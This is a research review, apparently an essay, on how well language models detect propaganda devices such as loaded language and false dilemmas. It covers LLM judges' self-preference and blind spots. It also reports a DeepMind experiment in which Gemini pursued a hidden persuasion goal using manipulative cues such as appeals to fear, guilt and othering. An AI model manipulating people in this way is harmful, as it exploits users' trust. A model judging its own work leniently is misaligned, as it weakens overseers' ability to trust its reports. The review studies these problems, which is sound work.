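Gemini seemed to handle subtle rewrites better than GPT-4.1 Mini, but part of its lead comes from flagging every kind of text more often. It flagged nearly half of the human texts that annotators had labelled non-persuasive. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged subtle rewrites only eight percentage points more often than non-persuasive human texts, so its flags barely distinguish between the two.

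The same calculation for ChangeMyView gives false-positive rates between 80% and 95%, despite the instruction to answer no when unsure. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged about 81% of the persuasive human texts and 80% of the non-persuasive ones. Much of this error probably comes from the labels. All the texts come from conversations in which someone is trying to change another person's mind, so a text labelled non-persuasive may be a failed attempt to persuade. An audit of chat answers could have the same problem, since nearly any advice is meant to influence the reader.

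### Do the judges miss more in their own text?

The subtle rewrites in Persuaficial are the best place to check whether judges miss persuasion more often in their own text, because the judges caught nearly all the texts written from a summary. The next table shows each judge's F1 on the subtle news rewrites by each model, with its score on its own text in bold. The non-persuasive half of the data is the same for every model, so scores in a row differ only because of how many rewrites the judge caught.

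| Judge | GPT-4.1 Mini's text | Llama's text | Gemma's text | Gemini's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | **0.38** | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | **0.48** | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.62 | 0.67 | **0.62** | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.62 | **0.68** |

Judges did not consistently do worse on their own text. Averaged over the three English samples, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.46 on its own subtle rewrites and 0.47 on the other models' rewrites. For Llama the figures were 0.54 and 0.52, for Gemma 0.61 and 0.65, and for Gemini 0.66 and 0.64.

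Gemma has the largest gap, but the other three judges also did worst on Gemma's news rewrites, so its text was probably just harder. A fairer comparison adjusts for both the judge's strictness and the writer's difficulty:

expected recall = judge's average + writer's average − overall average

On the news rewrites, Gemma as a judge caught 63.7% on average, the four judges caught 46.4% of Gemma's text, and the overall average was 51.0%. From these averages, Gemma's expected recall on its own text is 59.1%, and its actual recall was 60.6%. Four judges and three English samples give twelve such comparisons, and in all of them actual recall was within two percentage points of the expected value, sometimes above and sometimes below.

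This is fairly good evidence against a large bias when models judge short texts of unknown authorship. It doesn't show what happens when the context makes clear that the model wrote the draft, as when a user asks it to check its last answer. The texts were also reworkings or summaries of human passages, written on instruction. In an ordinary draft, more of the choices are the model's own, and any devices may be unrequested.

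*Spontaneous Persuasion* comes closer to naming devices in ordinary answers. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label persuasive techniques in replies by five models, including Gemini itself. Gemini had matched experts' labels better than GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the study did not compare its errors on its own replies with those on other models' replies. For example, Gemini's replies had 6.9 percentage points more "reflective thinking" than the average across models, which could be a habit of Gemini's writing or could partly reflect how Gemini labels its own prose.

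### Knowing a definition and applying it

To keep propaganda devices out of its drafts, a model would have to be able to define the devices, identify them when asked, and remove them without being asked. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a model might correctly define a false dilemma and still leave "Either the council drops the charge or the town centre dies" in its draft.

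In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues measured the gap between defining a concept and using it. They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including analogy and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to decide whether an example was an instance of it, write an example under given constraints, and edit a text so that it did or did not fit the concept.

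The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. For classification, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means random guessing. A random guess is right half the time, so the models misclassified about 27% of the examples.

The same study includes a test close to self-labelling, in which a model wrote either an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classified what it had written. The table converts some of the results from the paper's scale to the share of cases in which a model contradicted itself.

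| Model | Contradicted its own example |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% |
| o3-mini | 1.5% |

If GPT-4o writes an example of a slant rhyme and later denies that it is one, either the example was poor or the later judgement was wrong. The test measures consistency but does not separate these two cases. It also does not measure whether a model judges its own examples more leniently than other models' examples, because it does not compare its verdicts on the two.

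The two most consistent models in the table, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. Propaganda devices may also be harder than many of these concepts, because trained annotators often disagree about whether a phrase is loaded language, while whether a poem follows a rhyme scheme has a definite answer.

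### Self-preference in yes-or-no judgements

LLM judges often give their own answers higher marks than other models' answers, which could be leniency or could mean that their answers are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's score for its own response with a reference judgement of the same response. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises the same problem with earlier studies, where a strong model that preferred its own work to a much weaker model's may have been correct.

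Flagging a device is closer to a yes-or-no verdict than to a mark out of ten. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied verdicts of this kind. Twelve models judged whether answers met individual criteria, and the researchers calculated a ratio for each judge:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that it passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

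Suppose a judge misses 30 of 100 appeals to fear in its own drafts and 20 of 100 in drafts by unrelated models. The ratio of its miss rates is 30% / 20%, or 1.5. A judge that misses the same share in both sets has a ratio of 1, even if it misses many.

Pombal and colleagues first used criteria that a program can check, so the correct verdict was known. On instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve judges favoured their own outputs (a ratio above 1), though the difference was statistically clear for only two. On coding tests, most judges clearly favoured their own outputs. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models. Because 97% of its verdicts were correct, even a modest number of errors on its own code gives a very large ratio.

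One possible explanation is that a good programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. When the researchers compared only code of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 for most of the difficulty range, but it fell to zero for the easiest group.

They also tested medical advice, using criteria that require judgement. No computer program could check these answers, so the reference was the majority vote of five large models. GPT-5 scored its own advice about 4.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than its scoring of other models would predict. Two Llama models scored themselves more harshly than they scored others. The bias was stronger for negative criteria, which describe a fault that lowers the score. A judge that flags a device in its own draft, such as an appeal to fear, is also reporting a fault.

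These results suggest that it is safer to ask a model to mark devices in one draft than to ask which of two drafts has fewer, because judges showed much more self-preference when they chose between two answers than when they checked criteria. A majority vote by models from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more bias than asking about all of them together. More reasoning effort did not reduce the bias on the instruction-following test.

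### What the label "your own" changes

A model that favours its own work when judging may be responding to the work's style, or to information identifying the work as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by having models judge selections of ideas instead of prose they had written. Ten models each chose 20 ideas for a story from a fixed list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Every idea had the same wording whichever model chose it, so a selection could not reflect the writing style of the model that made it.

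When the judges did not know which model had made a selection, seven of the ten gave higher average scores to their own. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two neighbouring scores. The average self-preference was then almost zero, at 0.003 points.

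In a further experiment, Chae and colleagues chose pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, to which the judge had previously given similar scores. They presented each selection both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The "your own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "another language model" label. The actual source of the selection had no detectable effect.

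All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own" label than under the "another language model" label, but for different reasons. Compared with its unlabelled scores, Claude Opus 4.7 scored selections labelled as its own 0.28 points higher and did not reliably change its scores for those labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 barely changed its scores under "your own" but scored selections 0.34 points lower under "another language model". Comparing the two labels without the unlabelled scores would not have distinguished these patterns.

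The effect also depends on what the model judges. With written research proposals, the "your own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12. A model told to check "your own draft" may therefore not always flag fewer devices, and it might become stricter about some of them.

The answers that Pombal and colleagues used contained the models' own wording or code, unlike the story selections. Judges that were better at recognising their own output showed more self-preference, which could explain why the study found a bias without any label. The texts in Persuaficial were short and closely tied to human originals, so the judges may have had little to recognise.

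### Revising without being asked

If a resident asks a chat model for a letter about the parking charge and doesn't mention propaganda devices, the model would have to notice the loaded words in its draft and change them without being asked. Research on mistakes in mathematics suggests that models often fail to correct their own mistakes in this way, even when they could correct the same mistakes elsewhere.

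*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives models identical errors, either in their own output or as someone else's work. The "self-correction blind spot" is the difference in how often they correct the errors. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the blind-spot rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not use extended reasoning. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

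The models seem able to correct these errors but do not start doing so. On one set of school mathematics problems, they used words such as "wait" or "however" 179.5% more after errors from outside than after errors in their own output. When the researchers inserted "But" or "However" after a model's own error, the model corrected itself more often. *Self-Correction Bench* attributes the problem to training text that rarely shows a writer making a mistake and then fixing it.

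Mathematical errors are only loosely comparable to propaganda devices. A model has a reason to correct a wrong sum because it makes the final answer wrong, but a loaded word such as "callous" does not make later text wrong, and the user may even have wanted it. A model might therefore be even less likely to revise a propaganda device than a mathematical error, though these experiments do not test that.

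*Cross-Context Review* proposes that a model review its draft in a new session, where the draft arrives as outside text. It argues that reviewing in the same conversation presents the draft as the model's own output and so triggers the blind spot. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the paper does not measure the blind spot directly. A new session also removes the original request and any earlier discussion, so an improvement could have more than one cause.

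A model may add emotional wording even when a user asks for a revision. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human essays about self-driving cars with versions revised by models. The researchers counted words that a standard dictionary links to particular emotions. Human revisions changed these counts very little, while model revisions increased positive wording by 37% to 54% and negative wording by 24% to 38%, depending on the model. The changes were larger when the models had no expert feedback.

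This kind of word count is only a rough guide to loaded language, because it counts "danger" as emotional in a plain safety warning as well as in a scare story. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a general request to improve a draft will remove its propaganda devices.

### An experiment to isolate self-leniency

A direct test could combine the labels used by Chae and colleagues with human annotation of propaganda devices. Researchers would ask several models for ordinary drafts, such as letters, summaries and advice on local policies, and for some campaign material, where devices are more likely. Human annotators would mark every span that contains a device, without knowing which model wrote the draft. They would also mark the sentences that contain none, so the test could measure false alarms on neutral machine-written prose, which Persuaficial does not cover.

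Each judge would then read every draft under three conditions, in a new session each time: labelled as its own, labelled as another language model's, and unlabelled. Half of the drafts would actually be the judge's own. The draft, instructions and device definitions would be the same under all three conditions, so any difference in flags beyond the model's normal variation must come from the label. Comparison with the unlabelled condition would show whether the judge flags less when a draft is labelled as its own or more when it is labelled as another model's.

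The reference labels should come from people, because a model's labels could contain the bias under study. *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (2026), a study of influencers' posts, shows the risk. Claude checked the study's labelling system and usefully identified faults, including a rule for capital letters that fired on 78% of posts. But Claude's own labels, compared with human ones, had an F1 of only about 0.60. The paper concludes that checks by a model overstate a system's accuracy.

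F1 would be the wrong measure of self-leniency. In this invented example, the same judge reads 1,000 sentences under both labels, of which 100 contain a device and 900 do not.

| | "Your own draft" | "Another language model's draft" |
|---|---|---|
| Device sentences flagged | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Clean sentences flagged | 45 of 900 | 72 of 900 |
| Total flags | 105 | 142 |
| Precision | 57% | 49% |
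| F1 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The judge flags 26% fewer sentences when it treats the draft as its own, yet F1 hardly changes because fewer false alarms offset the missed devices. Researchers should therefore report recall and the false-positive rate separately for each label. In this example both fall, so the judge is less likely to flag a sentence whether or not it contains a device. If recall fell and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the judge would be worse at telling device sentences from clean ones when it treats the draft as its own.

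The test would need many marked devices. Suppose a judge changes its answer on 20% of device sentences when the label changes, flagging 15% only under "another language model" and 5% only under "your own". Recall is then ten percentage points higher under "another language model". Detecting that difference with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 155 device sentences, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 625. These figures are for one judge and one device and assume the sentences are independent. The whole 2019 PTC has only 134 spans of black-and-white fallacy, so for rare devices the researchers would need many drafts or would have to request the device.

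A judge might also recognise its own style and discount a false label. After it has marked the draft, the researchers could prompt it to guess who wrote the text, and separately analyse the sessions where its guess contradicts the label. Rewriting all the drafts in a uniform style would hide the author better, but it could also remove loaded words, and annotators would have to mark the rewritten drafts from scratch.

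Researchers could use the same drafts to test the other abilities. Before the main test, each judge would define every device, so that the researchers could tell ignorance of a definition from failure to apply it. In another set of sessions, the model would review the draft in the conversation where it wrote it, which would test the proposal in *Cross-Context Review*. Finally, the researchers would ask the model to improve the draft, without mentioning propaganda in the request, and annotators would count the devices before and after. The annotators would also have to check that the argument and the facts remained, since a model could remove every device from the Mill Street draft by deleting its last three sentences.

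## Can false dilemmas be detected as reliably as loaded words?

Detectors recognise false dilemmas less reliably than loaded words. In the SemEval-2020 task of naming the technique in a marked phrase, the winning system had an F1 of 0.78 for loaded language and 0.51 for the black-and-white fallacy. Even 0.51 is probably too optimistic for an audit, because the task did not require systems to tell a false dilemma from a genuine choice between two options.

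### Two sentences with the same wording

In this invented example, a council's contract with a bus company runs out on Friday:

- Either the council renews the contract by Friday or the contract ends.
- Either the council renews the contract by Friday or the buses stop.

"Either the council renews the bus contract by Friday or the contract ends" is a real either-or if the contract runs out on Friday. "Either the council renews the bus contract by Friday or the buses stop" is a false dilemma if the council could hire another company or run the buses itself. But if no other company could start in time and the council owned no buses, the same sentence would be a real either-or. A detector that reads only the sentence can't distinguish between these situations. If the writer had called the bus company "greedy", however, a reader could mark the word as loaded without knowing anything about the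 contract.

Da San Martino and colleagues chose techniques that a reader can judge from the text alone. The black-and-white fallacy only partly fits, because its definition requires that more possibilities exist "in fact". Annotators have to supply the missing options from general knowledge, which is easy for a slogan about war and peace but much harder for a draft about one town's bus contract.

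A false dilemma doesn't need the words "either" and "or". The annotation guidelines for the news corpus include the example "I thought you were a good person, but you weren't at church today", which implicitly assumes that people either go to church or are bad. The category also covers "There is no alternative to war", which offers a single option. Another example, "either we go to war or we will perish", is also an appeal to fear, so a detector that gives each passage only one label will miss one of the two techniques.

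The options may also be spread over several sentences. Suppose a model writes: "The council could keep the parking charge. It could cut the evening buses. It has to do one or the other." The last sentence makes the false claim, but the options are in the first two. If the next sentence adds that a smaller charge is possible, the draft as a whole no longer omits the alternative. A classifier that processes one sentence at a time evaluates the claim without the options or the correction. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, who used such classifiers on model-written articles, did not test for false dilemmas.

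An auditor could ask annotators separately whether the text presents only two options and whether it leaves out another realistic one. Annotators can usually answer the first question from the text alone, but they may need a fact sheet about the subject to answer the second. If two annotators disagree, their separate answers show whether they read the text differently or had different facts in mind.

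### The gap in the competition scores

The table gives F1 scores for naming the technique in a marked phrase, using the organisers' corrected scoring software. The baseline used only the length of the phrase.

| System | Loaded language | Black-and-white fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| ApplicaAI (1st overall) | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| aschern (2nd) | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Hitachi (3rd) | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| NoPropaganda (4th) | 0.78 | 0.09 |
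| Average of the top ten systems | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Baseline, length only | 0.46 | 0.00 |

The baseline scored 0.46 on loaded language, because loaded phrases are common and short, but zero on the black-and-white fallacy, or false dilemma. NoPropaganda nearly matched the winner on loaded language but recognised almost no false dilemmas. This hardly affected its overall score because false dilemmas are rare. An auditor who chose a detector by its overall F1 could easily pick one that misses nearly all of them.

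Scores for the black-and-white fallacy, the rare technique, are also unstable. Before the correction, ApplicaAI's F1 for it was 0.20 on the development articles and 0.49 on the test articles, while its scores for loaded language differed by only 0.03. Da San Martino and colleagues raised the overall score by combining systems, but this did not help with the black-and-white fallacy.

A shortage of examples is only part of the problem. ApplicaAI scored slightly higher on the black-and-white fallacy (0.51) than on appeal to fear (0.47), even though appeals to fear are more common in the corpus. Phrases such as "no alternative" may have helped it detect the black-and-white fallacy.

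Such cues can separate one technique from another when every phrase contains a technique, as in this competition. They are much less useful in a full draft, where the same words also describe real either-or choices. A fairer test would include pairs like the two bus sentences and measure how often a detector flags the harmless one.

### False dilemmas in generated arguments

In an early attempt to count fallacies in model-written arguments, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) found very few false dilemmas. For *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, they asked several models to argue for or against a position on 100 topics, then had GPT-4 judge whether each argument contained one of thirteen fallacies.

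The researchers repeated the test with a prompt that defined logical fallacies, gave two examples and told the model to avoid them. One version of Llama-2 also received relevant passages from Wikipedia. Each number in the table is a count out of 100 arguments.

| Model | Any fallacy, plain prompt | False dilemma, plain prompt | Any fallacy, with warning | False dilemma, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
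| Llama-2 (7B) | 55 | 1 | 21 | 0 |
| Mistral (7B) | 38 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 21 | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Llama-2 with Wikipedia | 37 | 3 | 19 | 1 |

These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The warning reduced the totals mostly by reducing circular reasoning, in which an argument assumes its own conclusion. Llama-2's total fell by 34 arguments, and circular arguments accounted for 24 of that drop, falling from 29 to 5. Mistral's total fell by 20, and circular arguments accounted for 19 of that.

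The warning's effect on false dilemmas is unclear. The count fell from seven to two across the four set-ups, but if the nine had fallen at random between the two prompts, a split at least that uneven would happen about 18% of the time. One false dilemma in 100 arguments is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. An auditor would need about 770 arguments from each model to reliably tell one that uses false dilemmas in 1% of its arguments from one that uses them in 3%.

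Testing more arguments would not remove GPT-4's errors as a judge. If it wrongly labelled just 1% of sound arguments as false dilemmas, it would report about one per 100 arguments from a model that never used false dilemmas. GPT-4 could also undercount because the prompt asked for only one fallacy per argument, so if an argument contained both a faulty generalisation and a false dilemma, at least one would go uncounted.

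The choice of topics also affects the count of false dilemmas. Mouchel and colleagues fine-tuned six versions of Llama-2 and tested them on two sets of topics. False dilemmas made up between 0% and 2.5% of the arguments on one set, and between 4% and 7% on the other, which came from a debating website.

One of those six versions used a training method that gives more weight to fallacies common in the training data. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it halved the share of fallacious arguments on the first set of topics, from 34.5% to 17%, but false dilemmas rose from 4 to 10 of 400 arguments. That rise could be chance, but an audit should still report each device separately, because the total can fall while some devices become more common.

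### How language models misjudge fallacies

Mouchel and colleagues used crowd workers to check GPT-4's labels in two ways. When workers were shown a label, the majority agreed with it in 95.5% of cases. When they had to choose the fallacy themselves, at least two of the three workers agreed on only 47% of 200 arguments. Accepting a plausible label is easier than finding the right one, so the 95.5% probably overstates GPT-4's accuracy. The researchers also classified 200 arguments themselves and found that GPT-4 often labelled a false claim of cause and effect as a faulty generalisation.

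Reasoning models can also err by finding too many fallacies. In *Socrates or Smartypants*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 502 Reddit posts with subtle logical errors, such as "Why do meteors always land in craters?", and on similar sentences generated for the study. Reasoning models were often worse than the other models at deciding whether a sentence contained a fallacy, because they overanalysed it and raised more false alarms. They were generally better at naming the type of fallacy.

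Overanalysis could be a particular problem with false dilemmas, because a determined reader can nearly always imagine another option. A model might flag the harmless bus sentence on the grounds that a court could extend the contract. The prompt should therefore require the model to name an omitted option that is realistic in the circumstances. An annotator can check a named option more easily than a label alone.

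The Reddit posts can't show how well this would work. False dilemma is one of the three rarest fallacies in the collection, which together make up only 1.77% of it, or roughly nine posts. Most of the posts are also jokes phrased as questions, not attempts to persuade.

Xu and colleagues wrote formal logic rules to generate more examples of eleven of their fourteen fallacies. They did not need a rule for false dilemmas because a language model already produced good examples when asked. So a model may be able to write convincing false dilemmas well before it can reliably recognise them in ordinary text.

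*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collects 46 tests of how well language models handle arguments. In one test, a model chooses among thirteen labels for a fallacious statement, and in another, it marks and names seven fallacies in a passage. Both belong to a group of five reasoning tests, on which the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged an F1 of 0.29, whether or not the prompt included four worked examples. With the 7-billion-parameter version, examples raised the average from 0.23 to 0.25, and an instruction to think step by step raised it to 0.27.

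These averages include tests of spotting personal attacks and choosing between two unstated assumptions, so they don't measure how well models detect false dilemmas specifically. The scoring also requires an exact match for marked passages, so a model gets no credit if it names the right fallacy but includes one extra word. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a few examples in a prompt will make a model a reliable judge.

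### Resisting a false dilemma

A model might resist a bad argument without recognising what is wrong with it. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested resistance with 1,952 factual questions and ten kinds of fallacious argument, including false dilemmas. Each test had three steps:

1. The model answered a question, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The test continued only if the answer was correct.
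2. The model read a false claim with no argument for it. The test continued only if the model did not accept the claim.
3. The model read up to three fallacious arguments for the false claim and answered the question again after each one.

The score is the share of cases in which the model had not switched to the wrong answer after three arguments. An answer of "unsure" counts as not switching.

GPT-4 scored between 70% and 93% against false dilemmas on the four sets of questions, DeepSeek-V3 between 83% and 96%, and the smallest Llama 3.1 model between 38% and 76%. False dilemmas were far from the most effective fallacy. The largest Llama 3.1 model averaged 74% against them but 29% against equivocation, which uses one word in two senses. None of these models is current, and the researchers queried GPT-4 in mid-2025, so newer models may resist better.

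The arguments also contained facts that another model had invented to support each false claim. A model that changed its answer may have been swayed by an invented fact rather than by the false choice. Comparing the ten fallacies with each other partly controls for this, because the arguments for each claim drew on the same material. A further control could list the invented facts without any fallacy.

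A high score may also mean that the model was sure of the answer. If a model knows that oxygen is the most abundant element, it can reject "either silicon or iron" without noticing that the choice is false. It may not know the facts behind a draft about a local bus contract, so it couldn't rely on them to reject a false choice there. An audit would need to ask the model which option the text leaves out, and Shen and colleagues did not test that.

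### Whataboutism, personal attacks and red herrings

DeflectBench, in which Kanke asked four 2026 models to deflect claims, covered whataboutism, red herrings and attacks on the speaker (ad hominem). It did not include false dilemmas, but the three fallacies it covered also depend on how a response relates to the claim it is supposed to answer.

The test used 80 claims, ranging from plain facts and widely held opinions to contested views and falsehoods. Each model responded to each claim five times for each of fifteen versions of the request. The two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, saw the claim and the response, but not the request or which model wrote the response.

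The two judges agreed well on ad hominem attacks (a kappa of 0.87) and whataboutism (0.84), and less well on red herrings (0.68). An insult is often visible in the wording, but identifying a red herring requires judging relevance. The judges could agree and still be wrong, and Kanke treats the finer distinctions as provisional until people have checked them.

Almost all refusals came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The subject of the claim had little effect on the refusal rate, which ranged from 19% to 30% across claims when averaged over all four models. The wording of the request had a much larger effect, and could move a single model's refusal rate from almost zero to almost 100%.

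Refusal rates also depended on which fallacy was requested. When the request gave no purpose, Claude refused 97% of requests for an ad hominem but only 15% for whataboutism and 2% for a red herring. GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern. Part of the difference may come from the test's design, because only the ad hominem requests named an opponent to attack.

When a request named a fallacy, 53% of Claude's responses and 42% of GPT-5.5's contained that fallacy. The percentages containing any fallacy at all were the same, so when the two models produced a fallacy, it was nearly always the one requested. Kanke concludes that they substitute a different fallacy about half the time when they comply, but that calculation seems to have counted refusals as mismatches.

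Response length strongly affects the results. Kanke measures density by counting the fallacy types in each response, from zero to three, and dividing by length. The table includes refusals. Its middle column is density multiplied by mean length, which gives the average number of types per response.

| Model | Mean length, tokens | Fallacy types per response | Fallacy types per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
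| Claude Opus 4.7 | 493 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 289 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 396 | 1.58 | 0.40 |
| Grok 4.3 | 65 | 1.43 | 2.19 |

DeepSeek used slightly more fallacy types per response than Grok, but Grok's density was more than five times as high because its responses were so short. Likewise, Claude used more types per response than GPT-5.5 but had a lower density.

This measure favours long responses for another reason. It counts each type of fallacy once per response, so six insults count the same as one, and repeating a fallacy adds length without adding to the count. Refusals also lower a model's density because their tokens count towards length, and GPT-5.5's refusals averaged 359 tokens. An auditor could avoid both problems by reporting refusals separately and counting every marked span in the remaining responses, per response and per 100 words.

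## How often do the devices appear in conversations with models, and do they change minds?

Published rates of persuasive or slanted wording in chat range from under 0.01% of model replies to nearly all of them, because researchers count different things in different conversations. In the everyday conversations studied in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, almost every reply contained a persuasive technique, but the most common ones were logical argument and framing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) looked for a shorter list of manipulative cues, including appeals to fear. At least one appeared in 8.8% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies when the model had a hidden goal of persuading people, and in 30.3% when it was instructed to use such cues. The extra cues had no clear effect on people's opinions about public policy.

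### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini

Akbulut and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person took part in a task about public policy, investment funds or food supplements. The policy task had three steps:

1. Participants rated their support for a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, from 0 to 100.
2. About a third of them read six cards that all argued for one side. The others discussed the policy with Gemini for at least five exchanges, while Gemini argued for one side.
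3. Participants rated the policy again. They could then sign a petition and give up part of a bonus payment as a donation to a campaign group, which the researchers had invented.

The researchers gave Gemini one of two sets of instructions. In the "explicit steering" version, they told it to pursue its hidden goal using particular manipulative cues. In the "non-explicit" version, they gave it the goal without the cues and told it not to invent facts or deceive the participant.

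The researchers chose eight cues after consulting outside experts. The table sets each cue beside the closest technique in the news lists.

| Cue | What the model does | Closest technique in the news lists |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a real danger or makes one up | Appeal to fear or prejudice |
| Othering and maligning | Attributes bad qualities to an out-group or blames it unfairly | Name calling, in part |
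| Doubt in environment | Makes the user distrust other people, institutions or the media | Doubt |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses the user to follow a group's norms | Bandwagon |
| False urgency or scarcity | Presses for a quick decision | Appeal to time (2023 list) |
| Appeal to guilt | Makes the user feel that they have acted badly | None |
| Doubt in the user's perception | Makes users distrust their own memory or judgement | None |
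| False promises | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to come | None |

Even where the names match, the definitions can differ. In the news corpora, a true warning can count as an appeal to fear if the writer uses it to win support for an idea. The DeepMind definition requires an exaggerated or invented danger. A model that cited accurate crime figures to frighten someone into supporting facial recognition could get the news label but not the DeepMind one. The DeepMind list also has no entry for loaded language or false dilemmas, so the 8.8% does not cover them.

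### How reliable are the two rates?

An LLM judge labelled all of Gemini's replies in the policy conversations. To check the judge, Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations on 499 replies from 271 conversations, some of them simulated. On clear examples, which two to five university professors had labelled, the judge had 94.8% accuracy, 92.8% precision and 93.8% recall.

The judge's accuracy fell to 57.3% on a harder set, which contained up to 100 replies for each cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. A comparison with experts' labels gave an alpha of only 0.15. The harder set left out obvious negatives, so it understates how well the judge handles ordinary replies. But it resembles the replies that the judge is likely to flag, so a flag on a borderline reply is weak evidence. The paper pools the eight cues in these accuracy figures, so they do not show how well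 the judge recognises appeals to fear.

The judge also has eight chances to raise a false alarm on each reply. If it wrongly reported each cue in 1.1% of clean replies, and these errors were independent, it would flag 8.8% of replies that contained no cue. In the researchers' simulated conversations, the judge flagged only 1.9% of replies in a control condition, compared with 22.3% for non-explicit steering and 64.5% for explicit steering, which suggests that its false alarms are rarer than that. Persuasive writing may cause more false alarms than neutral writing, but false alarms probably account for only part of the 8.8%.

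The rate of flagged replies was also more than twice as high in the simulated conversations as in the real ones. The researchers attribute this to differences in how real and simulated users behave. An audit that uses a language model to play the user could therefore overstate how often a model uses these cues with people.

In the real conversations, the most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering. Even the lower rate comes from a model with a hidden goal, so it does not estimate how often a chat model would use these cues when answering a resident's question about a parking charge.

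### Did the extra cues change minds?

The table shows the results for public policy. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or on the side that Gemini or the cards supported and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards that end of the scale. "Switched sides" covers people who started on the opposite side.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, goal only | Gemini, told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
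| Strengthened their opinion | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Both versions of Gemini changed opinions and obtained signatures more often than the cards did. The differences in donations were too small to be statistically clear. None of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two versions of Gemini, even though one used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other.

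This result does not rule out a moderate effect. The largest gap between the two versions was about three percentage points, for switching sides, with a margin of error of about six points. The manipulative instructions could therefore have raised the rate of switching by up to about nine points, or slightly reduced it.

The study also has no cue-free baseline, since it compares a version with more cues to one with fewer. If the judge's flags were independent, a conversation with five replies would contain at least one flagged cue 37% of the time in the goal-only version and 84% in the other. The cues cannot explain most of Gemini's advantage over the cards either. Gemini could answer questions and respond to objections, which a card cannot do.

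The manipulative instructions made a difference in the other two domains. In the investment task, 49% of participants strengthened their preference when Gemini was told to use the cues, compared with 42% when it had only the goal. In the supplement task, the figures were 59% and 50%, and participants also switched preference more often with the instructions, at 55% compared with 41%.

These results do not show that the cues worked. Akbulut and colleagues did not count cues in these conversations because they had checked the judge only on public policy. Participants in the supplement task found the goal-only version less helpful, rating it 2.7 out of 5, against 3.2 for the other version. In that task, the goal-only version did no better than the cards, and it did worse than them at strengthening preferences. It may simply have been poor at conversation, perhaps because it followed its instructions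 about accuracy too rigidly.

### Why did fear go with less belief change?

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether individual cues were associated with belief change in the policy conversations. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the conversation contained an appeal to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it contained othering or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. No cue was significantly associated with petitions or donations.

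Gemini selected which cues to use during each conversation, probably based on how the conversation was going, so the results don't establish that fear backfires or that othering works. For example, if Gemini used fear when a participant resisted its other arguments, fear would appear more often in conversations that were already failing to persuade.

In this invented example, an appeal to fear has no effect on anyone. Gemini uses one with 20 of 100 open-minded participants and with 60 of 100 resistant ones.

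| Participants | Changed their mind after an appeal to fear | Changed their mind without one |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded | 12 of 20 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Resistant | 12 of 60 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All | 24 of 80 (30%) | 56 of 120 (47%) |

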